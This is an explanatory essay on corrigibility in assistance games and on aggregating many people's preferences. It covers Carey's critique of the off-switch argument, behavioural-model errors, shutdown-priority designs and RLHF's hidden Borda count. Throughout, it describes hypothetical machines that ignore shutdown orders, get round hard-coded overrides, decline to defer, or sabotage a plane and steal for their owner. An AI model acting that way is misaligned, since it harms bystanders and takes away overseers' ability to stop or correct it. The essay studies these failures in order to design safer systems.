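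Carey objects that the test relies on the rest of the machine's model being sound. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but a bug makes the machine treat the two as the same action and do the bad one whenever it attempts either. The machine predicts her choices perfectly during the trial, so it passes the test and then does the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the machine has learned to ignore shutdown orders permanently. Milli and colleagues' test catches the fault they designed it for, but the machine can't notice a distinction that its own categories leave out.

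Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. The machine must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the machine's prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. MIRI's *New paper*, a note announcing Carey's work, also concludes that a machine which learns its utility function still needs other safeguards. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't describe one. In his own games, hard-coded shutdown worked until the machine found a way round it, which suggests that building the override is easier than removing the machine's incentive to get round it. Utility indifference was his best attempt at removing that incentive, but a gain of 0.01 was enough to make it fail.

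### Misreading the person

A machine with a flawless reward formula can still go wrong if it misunderstands how people's choices reflect their preferences. IRL needs a behavioural model to infer preferences from choices, and in the usual model people choose what is best for them, apart from some random error. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans tested this model on a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working has a reward of −1, waiting has a reward of 0, and the reward for finishing falls very slightly each day. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice puts it off until the ninth.

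After six days, an algorithm using the standard model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the algorithm attributes her behaviour mostly to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A second model, which allows for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards extra weight), never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

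An algorithm can misjudge what someone wants if it is wrong about what she knows. If she walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted a walk. Even a model that predicts behaviour accurately can be wrong about preferences. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A slightly flawed model of her real goal could easily do worse, so an algorithm that selects for accuracy may infer the wrong preference.

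In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out mathematically how accurate the standard behavioural models have to be. They ask whether an algorithm with unlimited observations would infer a reward function equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions are equivalent on a lenient standard if the same behaviour is best under both, and on a strict standard only if they rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

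A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error, even on the lenient standard. The common form of the noisy model used for Alice meets the lenient standard for anyone who has some chance of taking each action and is most likely to take the best one. It meets the strict standard only if its only mistake is about how noisy the person is. Neither result covers Alice, because for eight days she does something other than what is best for her.

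No standard model is robust to a wrong discount rate, which says how much less people value later rewards, or a wrong transition model, which says what their actions lead to. These are ordinary mistakes, since people are often impatient or misinformed. Skalse and Abate extend this result to a very broad class of behavioural models, which should include models learned from data, and find that restricting the possible reward functions makes little difference. However, the two standards treat any departure as a failure, so the proofs don't distinguish a harmless misreading from a disastrous one.

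When a robot has limited evidence, even a wrong assumption about how noisy a person's orders are can affect what it does. Milli and colleagues proved that their robot without a prior acts the same way whatever level of noise it assumes, but the behavior of the Bayesian robot, which is optimal when its model is correct, depends on that level. If it assumes a person is more erratic than she is, it gives her orders too little weight relative to its prior.

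### A small chance of a misleading answer

A correct behavioural model doesn't guarantee deference either. In Neth's version of the hotel example, where the booking is worth between −10 and 90, a chance of about 1.2% that the user's answer is misleading is enough for the assistant to book without asking. She may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically, or the assistant may have misheard. If her answer is the wrong way round with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth

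$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5 \;=\; 40.5-41\varepsilon,$$

which is less than the 40 from booking outright once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5/41.

More generally, let $B$ and $H$ be the expected benefit and expected harm from the off-switch theorem. Asking is the best choice as long as

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\min(B,H)}{B+H}.$$

Here $B$ is 40.5 and $H$ is 0.5. Both come from the assistant's prior, so a prior that assigns harm a low enough probability can make the threshold arbitrarily low. Carey's faulty machine is the extreme case. Under its own function the risky route can't do any harm, so $H$ is zero and the machine will ignore her if there is any chance of human error.

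Neth considers the reply that the assistant is behaving sensibly given its beliefs. He agrees, if its prior is reasonable, but returns to his doubt about whether designers can specify a good one. They could try to make the assistant ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but that would give it a false picture of human psychology and make it worse at many tasks. Neth also thinks rare failures matter, because a single one could be irreversible. In an example he takes from Russell, a machine carries out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

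### Replies to the objection

Adam Gleave accepts that faulty models are a problem for assistance games but points out that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. He adds that, as far as he knows, the researchers who devised assistance games never believed that the games secured obedience under Carey's assumptions. Milli and colleagues, including Russell, warned about faulty models before Carey did, which supports Gleave. So Russell's group did not overlook the problem, but this doesn't weaken Carey's argument that a shutdown button should still work when other parts of the system fail.

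Gleave also connects Carey's objection with MIRI's. Certainty may do no harm if a machine has learned someone's preferences perfectly, but it may if the machine is wrong. If it is wrongly certain that a woman loves vanilla ice cream and she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes and bring her vanilla, when a machine that was still uncertain might have done as she asked.

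Rachel Freedman replied that machines could also be uncertain about the human model. In the discussion of her and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a commenter argued that human irrationality is mostly harmless if the machine knows exactly how people err and its prior gives enough weight to the true preferences. The problem arises when the machine's model of human error or its prior is wrong. Freedman agreed that this is a severe problem. She thought that no model of people could be free of errors unless it simulated their minds, and preferred machines that could cope with such errors, perhaps by considering several human models at once.

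Steinhardt and Evans's second model is a small example of this approach. It worked for Alice because they had thought to include hyperbolic discounting. The machine would still misread a person whose quirks appear in none of its models. The same commenter observed that an assistance game lets people correct the machine's beliefs about its objective, but not the assumptions it uses to form those beliefs. Adding more human models lets people correct some of those assumptions, but they still can't correct the list of models itself.

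### Securing shutdown by other means

Several recent designs therefore make obedience a goal in itself, so it no longer depends on what the machine believes about human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to convert any goal, including one unrelated to human utility, into one that accepts shutdown.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* splits the machine's objective into five parts, which reward it, in order of weight, for deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The task reward has an upper limit, and Nayebi sets the weights so that no amount of it can make up for a failure to defer. In a single round, a machine with this objective would ask first despite Carey's sign error, even if its task reward strongly favored the risky route. The drawback is that it asks before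 every action, much like Carey's machine that lets the person break ties.

Nayebi also allows for errors in all five parts. In a single round, the chance of a safety failure is at most proportional to the size of the errors, so a small error adds limited risk. A sign error in the reward for deferring would be large enough to make this limit uninformative.

The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. It requires each safety margin to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the weights, where $\gamma$ is the machine's value for a reward one round away relative to the same reward now. One of those margins is smaller than the fourth weight, and the weights add up to more than four times that weight, so $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. The guarantee covers only machines that discount future rewards steeply, and its upper bound on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra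 round. Nayebi himself says that the design is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keep Russell's preference uncertainty. One of their two additions is to give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no gain on the task, however large, can justify evading it. Ordinary utilities can't express this when task rewards have no upper limit, because a large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty. Their design therefore ranks outcomes by the shutdown instruction first and uses the task only to break ties. They concede that this priority would be hard to learn from preference data, because whether people want the machine to shut down depends on what they have just told it. Carey's bug would also defeat this design and Nayebi's,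 because a machine that confuses shutting down with some other action can give shutdown top priority and still never do it.

The other addition is to let people have incomplete preferences, so that they may be unable to rank two options. Companies that train language models on human judgements usually make people pick the better of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may choose differently each time. The machine then has less reason to defer to her, even though the forced choice made her look irrational. They attribute such cases to people judging options by several utility functions at once. A shop worker deciding on a refund, for example, may care about both the shop's money and its returns policy, with no fixed way to trade one off against the other.

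## The difficulty of serving many people with conflicting preferences

A machine that serves many people has to make trade-offs, because what helps one person may harm another. Russell discusses this problem in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a chapter called "Complications: Us". He thinks the difficulty is deciding what to do when preferences conflict, which can happen even if everyone wants the same thing, such as to rule the universe. He doesn't think variety itself is the difficulty. A robot in a vegetarian household only has to predict what vegetarians want to eat, and in principle machines could learn a separate model of each of the eight billion people on Earth.

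### Loyal and impartial machines

The simplest design is a robot that serves only its owner. Russell imagines Harriet, who has arranged to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her anniversary dinner. Her robot, Robbie, resolves the conflict by causing a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet cares about other people, Robbie won't do such things, but if she doesn't, it may steal for her too. Russell thinks making her legally liable would only lead Robbie to act undetectably. Even a law-abiding Robbie would jump queues for her and walk past someone having a heart attack so that her ice cream didn't melt.

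A robot that gives everyone equal weight has the opposite fault of neglecting its owner. In Russell's example, Harriet comes home hungry, and her robot, Robbie, tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell suggests giving robots some extra loyalty to their owners, perhaps related to the price they paid, or having society compensate owners when their robots help others.

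In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that giving any extra weight to a robot's owner could bring back the problem of robots stealing for their owners. If Robbie counts Harriet's gains 10% more than other people's, taking $100 for her from a stranger who values it equally would look like an improvement. Hanson isn't alarmed, because he expects that if most people had robots, the other robots would watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it. This would work only if the robots were fairly evenly matched and had rules to enforce, so somebody would still have to decide how to balance one owner's interests against another's.

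### Harsanyi's theorem

For the impartial machine, Russell draws on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

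1. The ranking of lotteries for each person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, which says which lotteries are better all things considered, obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities represents the overall ranking,

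$$W = \sum_i a_i\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $a_i$ is a positive weight. The third premise implies that the overall value of a lottery depends only on the expected utility it gives each person. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries averages each person's expected utility and, by the second premise, averages the overall value as well. A function that respects every such average has to be linear. Mongin (1994) states the theorem with a weaker third premise, that the overall ranking is indifferent whenever everyone is. This gives the same form plus a constant, but doesn't by itself guarantee that the weights are positive.

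Many alignment researchers assume some form of preference aggregation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists maximising people's aggregate preferences as one of four linked theses, and finds that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four.

Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third premise. Suppose two people can either have 5 units of utility each or toss a coin, with 10 units for the winner and nothing for the loser. Each person is indifferent between the two options, so the premise requires the options to rank equally overall, even though the coin toss is certain to leave someone with nothing. The theorem also assumes a fixed population, so it offers no guidance on policies that change how many people will exist. Russell expects people to ask machines about such policies when they plan for climate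 change.

### Weights and comparisons between people

Harsanyi argued that an impersonal agent should weigh everyone equally, but his theorem doesn't establish this. Greaves accepts the criticism that it supports at most a weighted sum of people's utilities. Each person's utility function comes from a separate ranking, and multiplying the function by any positive number leaves that ranking unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how one person's units of utility compare with another's.

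In Russell's example, Alice may value a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1, or at −1000 and +1000. Either way, she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. Suppose a machine has one lollipop to give away and Bob values it at +2. The lollipop should go to Bob if Alice's first scale is right, and to Alice if her second is. Nothing she chooses for herself will reveal which is right, which is awkward for a machine that ultimately learns about preferences from behaviour.

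The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow concluded that comparing utility between people was impossible or meaningless. Russell is less pessimistic. He suspects that people's utility scales don't usually differ by very large factors, and that machines could start with a broad prior over the scales and refine it through observation and neuroscience. They could also use a common currency such as time, by asking how many minutes someone would wait in an airport lounge to avoid a pinprick. That helps only if a minute of waiting matters about equally to everyone, which is another comparison between people. His suggestions may well be good enough for small decisions, such as who gets a lollipop, but each adds an assumption that people's choices can't confirm.

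Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that these utilities merely encode how someone ranks lotteries, so adding them up isn't the same as adding up well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, and that the dispute is therefore mostly about words.

### People with different beliefs

Harsanyi's formula also fails when people disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

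A robot with equal fixed weights splits the cake, which is worth 20 to each of them. They would both prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, since each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights can produce this result. Critch and Russell prove that a policy which can't be improved for one person without making another worse off, by their own lights, must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed:

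$$w_i \;\longrightarrow\; w_i\,P_i(\text{observations}).$$

If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so Alice gets the whole cake. If everyone has the same beliefs, the ratio between the weights doesn't change, and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

In effect, the robot settles a bet that both people welcome beforehand because each expects to win, but one of them will be disappointed. The effect also compounds, so if three separate observations each favoured Alice's beliefs by nine to one, her weight would end up 729 times Bob's. Russell concedes that the formula sounds inegalitarian. A machine that followed it for years could end up giving little or no weight to people because they had been badly informed at the start.

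### Sadism, envy and pride

People also have preferences about each other. Russell divides Alice's utility into her own well-being, $w_A$, and a share of Bob's, and treats Bob in the same way:

$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\,w_B, \qquad U_B = w_B + C_{BA}\,w_A.$$

The factor $C_{AB}$ measures how much Alice cares about Bob. A machine that maximises the sum of the two utilities therefore maximises

$$(1+C_{BA})\,w_A + (1+C_{AB})\,w_B.$$

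If Bob cares about Alice ($C_{BA}=0.5$) and she cares nothing for him ($C_{AB}=0$), her well-being counts for 1.5 and his for 1. Russell acknowledges that this may look unfair to Bob, but says that in this model Bob, much like the parent of a newborn, is content with it. If Alice is malicious, $C_{AB}$ is negative, and if it is below −1, the machine does better by making Bob miserable.

Harsanyi proposed leaving out preferences that stem from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Russell agrees about sadism, and thinks designers may reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". He finds envy and pride harder because they are far more common. He gives Alice an envy coefficient $E_{AB}$ and a pride coefficient $P_{AB}$, which both apply to the difference between her well-being and Bob's:

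$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}w_B - E_{AB}(w_B-w_A) + P_{AB}(w_A-w_B)$$
$$= (1+E_{AB}+P_{AB})\,w_A + (C_{AB}-E_{AB}-P_{AB})\,w_B.$$

Envy and pride thus reduce the value Alice places on Bob's well-being, just as malice does. Russell warns that a machine may struggle to tell a caring but envious Alice from one who cares only a little. By his formula, the two can be indistinguishable. Alice's utility is $1.2\,w_A+0.6\,w_B$ if $C_{AB}=0.8$, $E_{AB}=0.2$ and she has no pride. It is $w_A+0.5\,w_B$ if $C_{AB}=0.5$ and she has neither envy nor pride. The second function is the first divided by 1.2, so both lead to the same choices. A machine told to ignore envy should credit the first Alice with more concern for Bob than the second, but it couldn't tell from her choices which Alice it was serving. Russell also worries that ignoring pride and envy could damage people's self-esteem.

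### Why uncertainty doesn't settle the conflict

In the off-switch game with a single rational human, pressing the switch shows that the action is bad, but with two people it may not. Suppose an action is worth +4 to Alice and −3 to Bob, and the machine weighs them equally. The total is +1, so the machine's objective favours the action. Bob, acting rationally, still presses the switch because the action is bad for him, but his decision doesn't show that it is bad overall.

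Preference uncertainty doesn't restore the machine's reason to defer. Suppose the machine knows that the action is worth +4 to Alice but thinks the action is equally likely to be worth −3 or +3 to Bob, who holds the switch.

| Machine's move | Total if Bob's utility is −3 | Total if Bob's utility is +3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Defer to Bob | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

This machine refuses to defer because nothing Bob could reveal would make the total negative. The causes that MIRI and Carey describe don't apply, since the machine still has something to learn from Bob and its model of him is correct. If the bad case were −5 for Bob instead of −3, acting would be worth 3 on average and deferring 3.5, so the machine would defer again.

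The original theorem still applies if whoever holds the switch presses it exactly when the weighted total of everyone's utilities is negative. But that person would have to know those utilities and the right weights, which would be difficult. Giving everyone a veto would block any action that harms anybody, and a majority vote would ignore how much each person stands to gain or lose.

Designers could make the machine uncertain about the weights too. However, Alice's and Bob's choices for themselves are evidence about their own preferences, but not about how much each of them should count. Without such evidence the machine would use its average weights, in line with Russell's own point that uncertainty a machine can't reduce doesn't affect its behaviour. Machines could learn people's opinions about fairness, and Russell wants his approach to accommodate people's different moral theories. But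 those opinions conflict as well, so the machine would need a rule for combining them.

### When people misreport their preferences

In the original assistance game, the human and the robot share a payoff, so the human has good reason to be honest. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, including Russell, 2020) extends the game to several people. The robot maximises a combination of their payoffs, such as the sum, but each person wants the best result for themselves and so has a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

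Suppose two people demonstrate their preferred room temperature to a robot that adopts the average. One honestly chooses 18 degrees. The other wants 22, so she demonstrates 26. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that the same trick works against a widely used family of algorithms that learn from demonstrations, and that a computer can quickly find the best lie. More generally, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that people can manipulate any method of collective choice unless it restricts the outcome to two options, lets one person choose, or picks at random between methods of those two kinds.

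People have more reason to be honest if they have to live with what they demonstrate. Let $\beta$ be the weight someone gives to the direct results of their own demonstration, relative to what the robot does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than $M$, Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is everyone's best policy whenever $\beta > M$. In a single choice, this is because a lie loses at least $\beta$ and gains at most $M$. Smaller values of $\beta$ can also help. With three voters, three options and plurality voting, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to vote strategically falls from 1/3 when $\beta=0$ to 1/9 when $\beta=1$.

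The condition is hard to meet. In their simulated grid world, the strategic player became honest only when $\beta$ was above 100. According to the first paper, the demonstration also matters less the more often the robot acts afterwards. People would therefore have the most to gain from lying to a powerful machine that acts for years based on brief training.

Even honest demonstrations can fail to reveal the best compromise. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues offer a partial remedy in which people choose repeatedly and the robot rewards only choices they haven't made before, so they also reveal their lower-ranked preferences. The researchers describe the general problem of manipulation as open.

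### Aggregation in language-model training

Companies that train language models already combine many people's preferences, often without choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. The standard reward model is trained as if all the comparisons reflected a single utility function, even though they come from many people.

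Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this procedure does when people disagree. With unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, it ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count,

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A} p(a,b),$$

where $A$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the proportion of comparisons in which people prefer $a$ to $b$. An answer does well if it usually beats the alternatives, by however small a margin.

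Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of users are high-income and gain 1 unit of value from seeing something else, while the other 20% gain 10 from information about the grant. The grant information is worth 2 per user on average and the alternative only 0.8, yet users prefer the alternative in 80% of comparisons, so it gets the higher score. The researchers add that people who give feedback have an incentive to misreport their preferences here too.

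"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proposes a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can reveal disagreement that an average would hide. In tests on data where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without information about which raters had judged which. Penalising answers with a wide range also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. This resembles Russell's preference uncertainty, but more data won't narrow the range if people really disagree. Someone still has to decide whether the chatbot should follow the average, protect the minority or avoid the subject.

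Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, including Russell, argued in 2024 that social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions, should guide such choices. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows where to begin, because with the theory designers can recognize that they are using a Borda count and work out what it ignores and who could exploit it. But the theory can't give them a rule that everyone will accept, and people who dislike the rule may prefer a machine of their own. Critch and Russell worry that two countries that can't agree on how a shared AI system should behave might each build their own and race each other, leaving both less time to make their systems safe.
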